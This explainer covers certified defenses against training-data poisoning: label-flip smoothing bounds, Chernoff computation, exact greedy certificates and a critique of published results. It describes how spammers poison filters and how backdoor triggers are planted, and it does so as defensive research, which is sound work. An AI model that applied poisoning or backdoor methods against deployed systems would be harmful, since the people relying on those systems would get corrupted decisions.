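# Certified robustness to poisoned training data: randomized training labels and nearest-neighbor votes

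## Poisoned training data and what a certificate promises

A classifier is a program that learns from a training set of labeled examples how to assign labels to inputs. Much of that data comes from strangers, such as users who flag emails, shoppers who write reviews, and people whose web pages a crawler collects. Data poisoning means changing a model's training data in order to change its predictions. A poisoning certificate is a proof that a prediction would have been the same even if an attacker had changed up to a stated number of training examples.

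Spammers can poison the training data of a spam filter that learns from users' reports, because they can also mark messages as spam or not spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that advanced spammer groups regularly report masses of spam as "not spam" to throw off the Gmail filter, and counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless, and that a more focused attack could keep particular emails from reaching a victim.

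Bursztein recommends limiting how much data any one user contributes, comparing each new filter with its predecessor, and testing it on a curated set of messages before launch. These measures are sensible, but they can't guarantee that false reports made no difference to the verdict on a particular email, as a certificate can. Suppose the filter trains on 100,000 reported messages and marks an incoming email as spam, with a certificate for 40 label flips (a label flip changes a training example's label but not its input). Then the same filter, retrained on any version of the data in which at most 40 labels differ, would still mark the email as spam. The operator doesn't need to know which labels are false. If spammers flipped at most 40 labels, a filter trained on the honest labels would have reached the same verdict, because the honest labels differ from the reported ones in at most 40 places.

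A certified prediction may still be wrong. The proof shows only that the prediction would not change under the poisoning it covers. Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that a certified prediction that is wrong "would have been wrong anyways".

### What the attacker may change

The number 40 is meaningful only if we specify what the attacker can do. A label-flip attacker can change at most r of the n training labels and cannot change the inputs. This describes the false spam reports fairly well, but it doesn't fully describe spammers, who also write the messages. If a filter trains on everything it receives, its training data will include examples the spammers wrote themselves.

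Broader threat models let attackers insert, delete or modify whole examples, both input and label, but papers count these changes differently. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use the symmetric difference, which is the number of examples that appear in one training set but not the other. A modification or label flip counts as two changes because it removes the old example and adds a new one. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, count each insertion, deletion or modification as one. They define poisoning size as the size of the larger training set minus the number of examples the two sets share. If an attacker modifies ten of 1,000 examples, the two sets share 990, so the poisoning size is 10 and the symmetric difference is 20. For ten insertions, both measures give 10. A certificate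 for "10 poisoned examples" can therefore cover ten modifications in one paper and five in the other.

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) let the attacker only add training data, because deployed systems constantly collect new data, whereas altering stored data would require breaking in first. They also assume the attacker knows the clean data and the learning algorithm, because a defense that depends on secrecy fails once someone reverse-engineers it.

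Backdoor attackers alter test inputs as well as training data. They plant training examples that carry a trigger, some fixed pattern, and a label of their choosing. The trained model behaves normally until it receives an input with the trigger. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner of an image. A certificate computed on an input that contains the trigger shows that the planted training examples did not decide the label. It does not show whether the trigger itself would have misled a cleanly trained model. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) evaluates attackers who corrupt training inputs and labels separately from attackers who corrupt training and test inputs.

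### One prediction, or the average over many

"Certified" has also described a different guarantee, a bound on average loss. Steinhardt and colleagues study a defender who discards outliers and then fits a classifier to the remaining points. They compute an approximate upper bound on the test loss that any attacker could cause by adding a given amount of poisoned data. The bound assumes that the dataset is large enough for training and test error to nearly agree, and that discarding outliers does little harm to the clean data. They certified a test error of at most 7% for distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s after an attacker added 30% poisoned data. This result used an idealized outlier filter based on the true center of each class. On a set of movie reviews, their own attack raised the error from 12% to 23% with only 3% poisoned data.

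A bound of 7% does not identify which cases make up the 7%. This hardly matters if the attacker is a spammer who wants more spam delivered overall, but it matters a great deal if the attacker cares about one decision. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons the data so that the model approves the loan. It also reports that relabeling two training images as "4" changed a digit classifier's prediction for a test image to "4". Such an attack would barely change the average.

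A pointwise certificate proves that the prediction for one test input stays the same under every poisoning attack up to a stated size. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, argue that this is a better guarantee than a bound on average loss for loan or parole decisions, where each person has an interest in their own case. Unlike that bound, their certificates also need no assumption about how the data are distributed. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) defines the guarantee as the budget any adversary needs to change a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. Covering only correct predictions would be a weaker requirement, but a learner usually can't tell which of its predictions are correct, and known methods meet the stronger requirement anyway.

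The certified radius of a prediction is the largest poisoning size that its pointwise certificate covers. Certified accuracy at poisoning size e is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies with a radius of at least e. Suppose the filter classifies five test emails. It gets four right, with radii of 0, 2, 5 and 9 label flips, and one wrong, with a radius of 12. The wrong prediction doesn't count despite its large radius, so certified accuracy is 80% at zero flips, 60% at one or two, 40% from three to five, 20% from six to nine, and zero after that.

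Without the correctness condition, the measure would reward a classifier that ignores its training data and always answers "spam", because its radius is infinite on every email. Rosenfeld and colleagues plot this constant classifier as a reference line, at 50% for two equally common classes. Where a certified curve falls below that line, the method does worse than not learning at all.

Levine and Feizi point out that certified accuracy is also pessimistic, because it assumes the attacker can use the full budget separately against each test input. In practice, a single poisoned dataset usually has to work against all of them. Certified accuracy is still a valid lower bound on accuracy under attack.

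### The vote-gap rule

Several certified learners predict by majority vote. The votes may come from the training examples closest to the test input, or from models trained on separate pieces of the data. The proof depends on how many votes one poisoned example can change.

Suppose the winning label has A votes, the runner-up has B, and one poisoned example can change at most one vote. The attacker does the most damage by moving votes from the winner to the runner-up, since each move shrinks the gap by two. After e such changes, the winner has A − e votes and the runner-up has B + e, so the winner is still strictly ahead as long as e < (A − B)/2. The certified radius is the largest whole number e that satisfies this, ⌈(A − B)/2⌉ − 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the tie-breaking rule favors the winner, the radius is (A − B)/2 rounded down.

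Take ten voters on one email, seven for "spam" and three for "not spam":

| Poisoned examples | Spam | Not spam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The certified radius is 1 if ties go to "not spam" and 2 if they go to "spam". The designer has to fix the tie rule in advance. Levine and Feizi, for example, give a tie to the label with the smaller index. With more than two labels, the attacker still needs the fewest changes to lift the runner-up over the winner. If the votes were six for "spam", three for "promotion" and one for "personal", two changes would put "promotion" ahead, while "personal" would need three.

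Half the gap is the tolerance in the worst case, when the attacker can switch votes. An attacker who can only remove votes, or only add them, closes the gap by one vote at a time and would need four removals to bring the email above to a tie. But one poisoned example may corrupt more than one voter. If a modification moves an example from one model's share of the data to another's, it can corrupt both models, so a tolerance of two corrupted voters covers only one such modification.

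Randomized smoothing extends the idea to votes that don't have to be counted one by one. It replaces a function's output with its most likely output when the input is randomly perturbed. Rosenfeld and colleagues apply it to the training labels, so the voters are the classifiers produced by all the random relabelings, and the winner's share of the vote determines the radius. "Label smoothing" here means randomizing the training labels, not the regularizer of the same name, which softens target labels during training.

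### Tight, exact, or the best any learner could do

A certified radius may be small because the proof is loose, because the method uses too little information about the learner, or because the task itself is sensitive to small changes in the training data.

A smoothing certificate uses only the winning label's vote share and the noise level, so its bound must hold for every classifier that could produce that share. The bound is tight if at least one of those classifiers can change its answer when one more label is flipped than the bound certifies. Rosenfeld and colleagues give two bounds for the same classifier. One is a short formula based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The other requires a longer combinatorial computation and is tight. For a given vote share, the tight bound certifies about twice as many label flips.

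*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calls a certificate exact if it gives the true number of changes that the learner survives, and treats an ordinary pointwise certificate as a lower bound on that number. It calls the true number the "certified radius", which can confuse comparisons with other work. If each of the ten voters in the earlier example is a model trained on a thousand emails, the vote-gap rule assumes that one flipped label can change a model's vote, but it might take twenty. The rule would then be correct but would badly understate how much poisoning the filter can take. If the voters are the training examples themselves, and the attacker only flips labels, each flip changes one vote and the rule is exact. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) describes the guarantees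 from smoothing and from partitioning the data as incomplete, and derives exact label-flip certificates for sufficiently wide neural networks.

Even an exact certificate applies to only one learner, and another learner might tolerate more poisoning. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture a limit for all learners. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a given input accurately, then no learner with a training set of size N can tolerate more than on the order of N/n insertions and deletions and still predict that input accurately. The intuition is that when one example in n is poisoned, a sample of n examples contains about one poisoned example on average, so the learner can no longer count on seeing the n clean examples it needs.

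Wang and colleagues prove the relation in a few settings. In the simplest, a perfect feature extractor has already sorted k classes into k separate clusters, so the learner only has to match labels to clusters. That takes at least on the order of k clean examples, and an attacker can reduce any learner to guessing by poisoning on the order of 1/k of the training set. Wang and colleagues exclude learners that ignore the data, because a constant classifier would otherwise be a counterexample. The general statement remains a conjecture. It also leaves out a constant factor, so N = 50,000 and n = 500 do not give a limit of exactly 100. The attacker in the conjecture can do more than flip labels, so the limit does not necessarily apply to a certificate against label flips alone.

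### Why the features have to be trustworthy

The vote-gap rule assumes that each poisoned example affects at most one voter. If the spam filter compares emails through features (numerical summaries of each message), and the operator learned the feature function from the same poisoned data, one planted email could shift the features of every message and therefore every vote. The count of ten voters would then no longer support a guarantee. Certificates for neighbor votes and for linear classifiers avoid this problem by assuming trusted features, meaning that a fixed function the attacker cannot influence computes the features of every input.

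The assumption is easy to meet when the attacker can only flip labels. The inputs are then unaltered, so the operator can learn features from them without using the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues do this for the CIFAR10 image set, and Levine and Feizi train each model in their ensemble on all the inputs but only its own small share of the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues also suggest that their defense covers clean-label attacks, which perturb an image until its features no longer match its correct label, because they consider this equivalent to changing the label. That claim seems too strong, because their proof holds the inputs fixed, and perturbing an image changes the feature matrix used to compute the classifier.

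Once the attacker can insert or modify training inputs, features learned from the training set are no longer protected, so the operator has to get features from elsewhere. In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues use histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed summary of the edges in an image that requires no training. They avoid pre-trained models there because those may be poisoned too. In a further experiment they use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. This improves the certified accuracy of their neighbor classifier on CIFAR10 at 500 poisoned examples by 43.0%, but the guarantee then depends on the uncertified assumption that CLIP is clean.

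Steinhardt and colleagues' 7% bound on the digit task applied to an outlier filter that knew the true class centers. When the filter had to estimate the centers from data that included 30% poisoned points, the attacker could move the centers, and test error rose to 40%. Defenses that rely on trusted data from outside can be attacked too, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) warns that they are particularly vulnerable to an attacker who manages to compromise that data.

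## Randomizing the training labels of a linear classifier

Rosenfeld and colleagues, who presented their method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020, take a majority vote among copies of one learner, each trained on the same inputs with a different set of random label errors. The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, but computing the majority would require retraining the learner for every set of random errors. They avoid this by using a linear learner that doesn't have to be retrained.

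### Training and prediction as one function

Randomized smoothing started out as a defense against attackers who alter test inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to an image and return the label that a classifier gives most often to the noisy copies. If there are two classes and the winner gets a share p of the noisy copies, no change to the image of Euclidean length less than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that length is 1.16.

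The proof depends only on the classifier's vote share, so the classifier can be any function that takes an input and returns a verdict. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a function that trains a model and then predicts with it. For fixed training inputs and one fixed test email, φ(Y) is 1 if the learner marks that email as spam after training on the label vector Y, and 0 if it doesn't. Only Y, a list of n zeros and ones, can vary.

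The smoothed classifier flips each label in Y independently with probability q, between 0 and ½, and evaluates φ on the result. It predicts the more probable outcome, whose probability is p. An attacker who flips r labels replaces Y with some Y′, and the same noise applied to Y′ produces a slightly different distribution over relabelings. The two distributions overlap heavily when r is small and q is close to ½, so a prediction with high probability under one should still have a majority under the other. A certificate needs to quantify the difference between the two distributions.

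### From a vote share to a number of flips

Rosenfeld and colleagues measure the difference with the KL divergence. For a label that the attacker left alone, the two distributions agree and the divergence is zero. For a label that the attacker flipped from "spam" to "not spam", the original noise produces "spam" with probability 1 − q and the poisoned version produces it with probability q. The divergence for that one label is

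(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q) + q log(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q),

with natural logarithms. Because the noise acts on each label independently, the divergences add up, and r flips give r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q).

The next step is to find how much divergence the attacker needs. Running φ on a relabeling reduces it to a single yes or no, and no such processing can increase the KL divergence between two distributions. To overturn the verdict, the attacker has to bring the winner's share from p down to ½. The divergence between a fair coin and a coin with bias p is

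½ log(1/(2p)) + ½ log(1/(2(1 − p))) = −½ log(4p(1 − p)).

If the r flips produce less divergence than this, they can't have brought the share down to ½. The verdict therefore survives whenever

r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)).

With q = 0.4 and p = 0.99, the attacker needs a divergence of 1.614, and each flip supplies 0.2 × log 1.5 = 0.0811. Since 1.614 / 0.0811 = 19.9, the certificate covers 19 flips. The size of the training set affects this number only through p, since a learner with more data usually keeps a larger majority under the same noise rate.

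A higher noise rate q reduces the vote margin needed to certify a given number of flips. Certifying ten flips requires the losing verdict to get no more than 5.2% of the vote at q = 0.4, but less than one part in 10⁸⁰ at q = 0.0001. But more noise also corrupts more of the training labels, so the copies disagree more and p falls. Which effect is larger depends on the learner and the data.

### The best bound that the vote share allows

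The KL formula is easy to compute, but it loses information by summarizing the difference between two distributions in one number. A better approach is to find the lowest share that any function φ with share p under the original noise could have under the attacker's noise. Cohen and colleagues do this for Gaussian noise with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical test between two hypotheses. The worst φ has its losing votes where the attacker's noise is most likely relative to the original noise. For Gaussian noise on an image, this φ is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation.

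For label noise, only the r labels that the attacker flipped matter. Let K be the number of these on which a random relabeling agrees with the original Y. K follows a binomial distribution with r trials and success probability 1 − q under the original noise, and q under the poisoned noise. The ratio of a relabeling's probability under the poisoned noise to its probability under the original noise depends only on K and is largest when K is small. So the worst φ assigns the losing verdict to the relabelings with the smallest K, until their total probability under the original noise reaches 1 − p.

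With q = 0.4, p = 0.99 and r = 33, the number K of the 33 labels that agree with Y averages 19.8 under the original noise and 13.2 under the poisoned noise. The worst φ votes against the original winner on the relabelings with the smallest K, up to a total probability of 1% under the original noise. Relabelings with K ≤ 12 have a probability of 0.52% and those with K = 13 have 0.82%, so the 1% includes all of the former and 59% of the latter. Under the poisoned noise, these same relabelings have a probability of 40.6% + 0.59 × 14.1%, or 48.9%. The original winner still has 51.1% of the vote, so the prediction doesn't change. With r = 34, the same calculation leaves it with 49.2%, so there is a φ whose prediction changes.

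The tight certificate therefore covers 33 flips, while the KL formula certifies 19. A normal approximation to the binomials gives 32 instead of 33. Under that approximation, the ratio of the tight bound to the KL bound rises from about 1.6 for a bare majority towards 2 as the vote approaches unanimity. This agrees with the comparison by Rosenfeld and colleagues at q = 0.4, where they report that the tight bound is "approximately twice" the KL bound.

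Label flipping is an easy case because the likelihood ratio depends on a single count. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* notes that the Neyman–Pearson approach gets hard once the defender also subsamples the data or adds noise to the features, since each new combination needs its own derivation by hand. The paper instead generalizes the KL argument by bounding one or more divergences between the two noise distributions, then checking whether any outcome within those bounds could put the runner-up ahead. Hockey-stick divergences give tight certificates this way, and the KL divergence gives the looser formula above.

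### Replacing random sampling with a weighted sum

Both bounds depend on p, which nobody can calculate exactly for most learners. The standard approach estimates p from random draws, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty. For label noise, each draw would require training a new classifier. Rosenfeld notes that a meaningful bound takes thousands of draws and calls this "wildly intractable".

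Sampling is even less practical at low noise rates. At q = 0.0001, the KL formula certifies even one label flip only if the losing share is below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Establishing that with 99.9% confidence would take nearly three billion draws, all giving the same class.

Linear regression avoids both problems. Rosenfeld and colleagues first pass every input through a fixed feature map, which gives a matrix X with one row of k features for each of the n training examples. They then fit the labels, coded as 0 and 1, by ridge regression. This is ordinary least squares with a penalty λ on large coefficients. The score for a test input with features h is

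score = αᵀy, where α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h.

The score is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the classifier predicts 1 if the score is at least ½. The weight αᵢ measures how much training example i matters for this test input, and it does not depend on any of the labels. Retraining on new labels therefore only means recomputing the sum with different zeros and ones. The matrix X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ is the same for every test input, so the defender computes it once.

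Rosenfeld and colleagues set λ with a formula that includes an estimate of the label noise, which they get from an unpenalized fit to the same labels. The weights therefore depend on the data under attack, though the proof treats them as fixed.

The remaining task is to bound the probability that a randomly relabeled sum falls on the wrong side of ½. Let S be that random sum. For any t > 0, S ≤ ½ holds exactly when e^(−tS) ≥ e^(−t/2), and Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. This gives the Chernoff bound

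P(S ≤ ½) ≤ e^(t/2) × E[e^(−tS)].

The labels flip independently, so the expectation is a product with one factor per training example. The factor is q + (1 − q)e^(−tαᵢ) for an example labeled 1 and (1 − q) + qe^(−tαᵢ) for an example labeled 0. Every t gives a valid bound, and the defender wants the smallest bound. The logarithm of the bound is convex in the single variable t, so Newton's method, which repeatedly fits a parabola and moves to its lowest point, finds the minimum quickly.

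A negative t gives the corresponding bound on the opposite event. The program searches over all t and predicts 1 if the best value, t*, is positive. It takes 1 minus the bound as a lower limit on p and plugs that into the KL formula, rounding down. The procedure involves no random draws, so the certificate holds with certainty as long as the features and weights really are fixed. When the bound is above ½, it doesn't establish which verdict has the majority. The program still predicts from the sign of t*, but with a certified radius of zero.

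### What the program computes in a small case

Consider a filter with a single constant feature and no penalty, trained on 100 reports, 80 of them "spam". Every weight is 1/100, so the score is simply the fraction of spam labels, 0.8. An attacker can flip 30 of the 80 spam labels and leave the score at exactly ½, which still counts as spam, so the filter survives 30 flips and fails at 31. The certificate from the Chernoff bound and the KL formula depends heavily on q:

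| Noise rate q | Bound on the losing vote share | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.475 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻³⁸ | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 1 × 10⁻⁹⁷ | 12 |

At q = 0.4 the true losing share is about 9%, but the Chernoff bound overstates it so much that no flips can be certified. As q shrinks, the number of certified flips rises slowly towards 15, half the true tolerance. Using the tight bound instead of the KL formula would certify 24 flips in the last row.

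The minimizer t* is positive exactly when the average of S is above ½, because the logarithm of the bound is convex in t and its slope at t = 0 is ½ minus that average. The average equals (1 − 2q)αᵀy + q∑αᵢ, which is a weighted sum of the labels plus a constant. The program's prediction is therefore a linear rule with a slightly shifted threshold, and for a linear rule one can compute exactly, without any noise, the smallest number of label flips that would change the prediction.

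The smoothing theorem protects the majority vote, but the program outputs the sign of t*, and the two could in principle disagree on a nearby labeling where the Chernoff bound is inconclusive. However, if the Chernoff bound on the observed labels is B, any attack that lowers the average of S to ½ must create a KL divergence of at least log(1/B). When B is below ½, this is always more than the certificate allows the attacker, so the program's output is safe too.

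### More than two labels

With K labels, Rosenfeld and colleagues replace the vector of zeros and ones with K such vectors, one per label, and predict the label with the highest score. The noise changes a label with probability q, to one of the other K − 1 labels chosen at random. One flip by the attacker then produces a divergence of

(1 − Kq/(K − 1)) log((1 − q)(K − 1)/q),

which reduces to the earlier expression for K = 2. Any particular wrong label is now rarer under the noise, so an attacker who plants one shifts the distribution further. At q = 0.012 the divergence per flip is 4.3 with two labels and 6.5 with ten, and the same vote share certifies about a third fewer flips.

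The program applies the Chernoff bound to the difference between the scores of two labels, i and j. Each training example adds its weight times +1, 0 or −1 to this difference. For an example labeled i, the factor is +1 with probability 1 − q and −1 with probability q/(K − 1), and these probabilities are swapped for an example labeled j. For an example with any other label, the factor is +1 or −1 with probability q/(K − 1) each. The program minimizes the bound over t for every pair and returns the label whose largest bound on the probability of losing to another label is smallest.

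This protects the label that beats each rival in more than half of the relabelings. The smoothed classifier is defined to return the label that comes first most often, which can be a different one. If the scores rank A, B, C in 30% of relabelings, B, A, C in 40% and C, A, B in 30%, then A beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, but B comes first most often. At most one label can beat every rival in this way, so the pairwise winner is still a good classifier to certify. The two definitions agree when one label dominates, as it must for a large radius.

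### Results on five datasets

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on five tasks. Three had two labels, and these were MNIST 1/7 (handwritten 1s and 7s), Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet), and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews). The other two had ten labels, and these were full MNIST (all ten handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories).

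The features come from a different source in each case:

- For MNIST 1/7, a small neural network trained on the other eight digits supplies 50 features.
- For full MNIST there are no other digits to learn from, so the features are 30 components from independent component analysis, which ignores the labels.
- For CIFAR-10, SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabeled images, supplies features that the researchers compress to 128 dimensions.
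- For Dogfish, a 50-layer network learned from ImageNet with every dog and fish removed.
- For IMDB, the features of a review are the average of its words' vectors in a model that Google trained on news text.

The table gives certified accuracy at one flip and at 100 flips, each at the best noise rate the paper reports, except that both Dogfish entries use q = 0.0001.

| Dataset | Training labels | Constant classifier | Certified, 1 flip | Certified, 100 flips |
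|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 13,007 | 50% | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| Full MNIST | 60,000 | 10% | 57.1% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10% | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 50% | 89.5% | 51.7% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 50% | 75.9% | 53.9% |

All these numbers use the KL formula. The tight bound would increase the certified radii, by somewhat less than a factor of two for most predictions.

For Dogfish, the paper also lists 93.67% at one flip for q = 0.05, which looks like a copying error. That value is higher than for any smaller noise rate and identical to the undefended model's figure in the same column, and the next entry in the row drops to 78.33%.

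#### MNIST 1/7 and the price in accuracy

The undefended models are neural networks trained on clean data, with all but the last layer then frozen. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked them by flipping training labels in order of their estimated influence on the test input or their distance from it. They call these attacks "quite rudimentary", so the undefended accuracies are upper limits that a better attacker would push lower, while the certified accuracies are lower limits.

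| MNIST 1/7 | 100 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, under attack | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Certified, q = 0.3 | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| Certified, q = 0.4 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| Certified, q = 0.475 | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

At 100 flips, the certificate doesn't show that the defense helps, because the undefended model gets more test images right under the known attacks than the certificate guarantees. At 500 flips, a little under 4% of the labels, certified accuracy is 28 points higher than the undefended model's accuracy under those attacks. At 2,000 flips, 15% of the training set, certified accuracy is still 63.8% with q = 0.475.

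The last row is less impressive than it looks, because at q = 0.475 the classifier certifies only 72.9% even at a single flip, and a constant classifier would get 50% at any number of flips. An operator has to choose q before knowing how many labels are false. Here the options range from certifying 94% at one flip and 41% at 2,000 flips to certifying 73% and 64%, respectively.

Without an attack, the best smoothed classifier labels 94.5% of test images correctly, against 99.1% for the undefended network. Much of this loss comes from the ridge penalty. When the penalty is removed, the linear classifier reaches almost 100% accuracy but certifies far fewer flips, because the unpenalized weights make the score more sensitive to random label errors. On the ten-label tasks, the penalty made little difference. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that their estimate of the label noise is inaccurate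 there.

#### CIFAR-10 and a misplaced decimal

The paper's text says that the classifier with q = 0.12 certifies 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to 175 label flips. The detailed results don't support that noise rate. They list q = 0.012, 0.025 and 0.1:

| CIFAR-10 | 100 flips | 200 flips | 400 flips | 50% reached at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.012 | 62.3% | 44.9% | 12.0% | 171 flips |
| q = 0.025 | 59.5% | 40.5% | 5.5% | 150 flips |
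| q = 0.1 | 53.8% | 30.2% | 2.1% | 116 flips |

The last column is a straight-line interpolation between 100 and 200 flips, and only q = 0.012 comes close to 175. In addition, according to the text, the classifier stays above the 10% of random guessing up to 427 flips, and at 400 flips only the q = 0.012 row is still above 10%. So the correct value is almost certainly 0.012. The 427 flips, described in the text as approximately 1% of the training set, are exactly 0.85%.

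Rosenfeld and colleagues infer from their CIFAR-10 results that a learner that is more sensitive to label flips needs a lower noise rate, because heavy noise makes its votes nearly random. The results on full MNIST are less clear. Of the three noise rates they list, 0.0125 is best at 100 and 200 flips, and 0.05 is best from 300 flips onwards. The 0.05 rate certifies 34.0% at 300 flips and 20.1% at 500 flips, which is less than 1% of the labels.

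#### Dogfish and what the noise contributes

The paper's headline result is for Dogfish, where the attack changes the undefended model's predictions on more than 99% of the test images with at most 23 label flips (1.3% of the training labels). Against the same number of flips, the smoothed classifier with q = 0.0001 certifies 81.3% of the test images. An attacker would need more than four times as many flips against each test image to bring that share below 50%.

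The certificate is sound, but the noise can't be what makes this classifier robust. With 1,800 training labels and q = 0.0001, a random relabeling leaves every label unchanged with probability 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰, or 83.5%. That is a majority, so the smoothed classifier always makes the same prediction as plain ridge regression on the unrandomized labels. The 81.3% is therefore a certificate for ridge regression with pretrained features, and the noise serves only to prove it. The comparison with the undefended model is then largely between ridge regression and a network whose last layer amounts to logistic regression.

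A certificate of 100 flips at this noise rate requires the losing share to be below roughly 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, but ordinary double-precision numbers only go down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used a high-precision arithmetic library, and below q = 0.0001 the optimization required too much computation. Sampling could not have established bounds this small, so the method depends on the Chernoff bound at low noise rates.

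#### IMDB

Film reviews are the hardest of the binary tasks. Without an attack, the noise hardly affects accuracy, which is 79.11% at q = 0.01 and 78.96% at q = 0.1. But certified accuracy falls quickly as the number of flipped labels grows. At 200 flips, 0.8% of the labels, it is below 50% at every noise rate listed, which is worse than a constant classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the features, since most words in a review have nothing to do with whether the writer liked the film.

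They also say that smaller noise gave larger certified accuracy on IMDB, but their detailed results show this only from 100 flips onwards. At one flip, certified accuracy is 75.9% for q = 0.1 and only 62.8% for q = 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal accuracy without an attack.

The likely explanation is a small sample. To the four digits given, every entry is a whole multiple of 1/102 for q = 0.01 and of 1/143 for q = 0.025. Rosenfeld and colleagues apparently certified only one or two hundred of the 25,000 test reviews at each rate. With 102 reviews, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so we can't tell from the IMDB figures which noise rate is better.

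### How much robustness the proof misses

Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own classifier to see how far the certified radius falls below the true one. Since the score is a weighted sum, the attacker can calculate exactly how much each flip would change it, and flips the labels with the largest effect first. This gives an upper limit on the classifier's robustness to compare with the certified lower limit. On MNIST 1/7 the two limits differ by less than ten percentage points of accuracy, and the gap shrinks as q decreases. The limits are also close on Dogfish.

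Rosenfeld and colleagues hesitate to call this attack optimal, because the program predicts from the Chernoff calculation and never computes the true vote share. A different set of flips might damage the calculation more than the vote. This concern does not apply to the verdict, because the sign of t* depends only on the average score. Each flip moves that average by a fixed amount, so no other order of flips can change the verdict sooner if the weights are held fixed. This may also explain why the attack succeeded about equally often at every noise rate on Dogfish, since at low noise rates the average score is almost the same linear rule.

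They attribute the remaining gap to the Chernoff bound. The KL formula must account for part of it too, since it can certify as few as half the flips that the same vote share could support. In the 100-report example at q = 0.0001, replacing the KL formula raises the certificate from 12 flips to 24. The true tolerance is 30, so the noise and the Chernoff bound account for only the remaining six flips.

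## Counting the worst label flips exactly

Ridge regression on trusted features gives every training label a fixed weight, so flipping a given label changes the score by the same amount regardless of the other labels. A defender can therefore compute the worst attack directly, without adding noise.

### The greedy attack

Each label y is +1 for "spam" and −1 for "not spam", and the score for a test email is w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, where the weights w do not depend on the labels. The filter marks the email as spam if the score is positive. Let aᵢ be training example i's contribution to the winning verdict, which is wᵢyᵢ if the verdict is "spam" and −wᵢyᵢ if it is "not spam". These contributions add up to a positive margin S. Flipping label i changes its contribution to −aᵢ, which reduces the margin by 2aᵢ. A set of flips overturns the verdict if the original contributions of the flipped examples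 add up to more than S/2.

The attacker can change the verdict with the fewest flips by flipping the labels with the largest contributions first, until their total passes S/2. No set of k labels has a larger total than the k largest, so if those fall short, every other set of k labels does too. If the verdict changes at the k-th flip, the certified radius is exactly k − 1. The calculation takes no longer than sorting n numbers, and it also identifies the labels in the attack, which the operator can check by hand.

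Suppose five training emails labeled "spam" have weights 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and two labeled "not spam" have weights of 0.05 each. "Spam" wins by 0.9 to 0.1. Flipping the label of the heaviest email makes "not spam" win by 0.6 to 0.4, so the radius is zero. If all seven weights were equal, "spam" would win by five to two and would still win after any one flip. A nearest-neighbor classifier takes an equal-weight vote, in which the k nearest examples have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0.

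*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) used the greedy method to check whether biased labels could have changed a prediction. In its example, a company trains a linear regression on its employees' salaries and uses it to set offers for new hires. Past underpayment, rather than an attacker, may have distorted the data. The user specifies how many labels may be wrong and by how much. For instance, up to k women may each have been underpaid by up to $2,000, while the men's salaries are correct.

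The method multiplies each label's weight by the largest error allowed for that label and changes the k labels with the largest products. With weights −1 and 2 and labels 3 and 4, the prediction is 5. If one label may be off by 1, the attacker would pick the second label, so the prediction can be anywhere between 3 and 7. In the salary example, raising one employee's pay by $10,000 lifts a new hire's predicted salary from $85,720 to $90,956, which means this employee's label has a weight of about 0.52.

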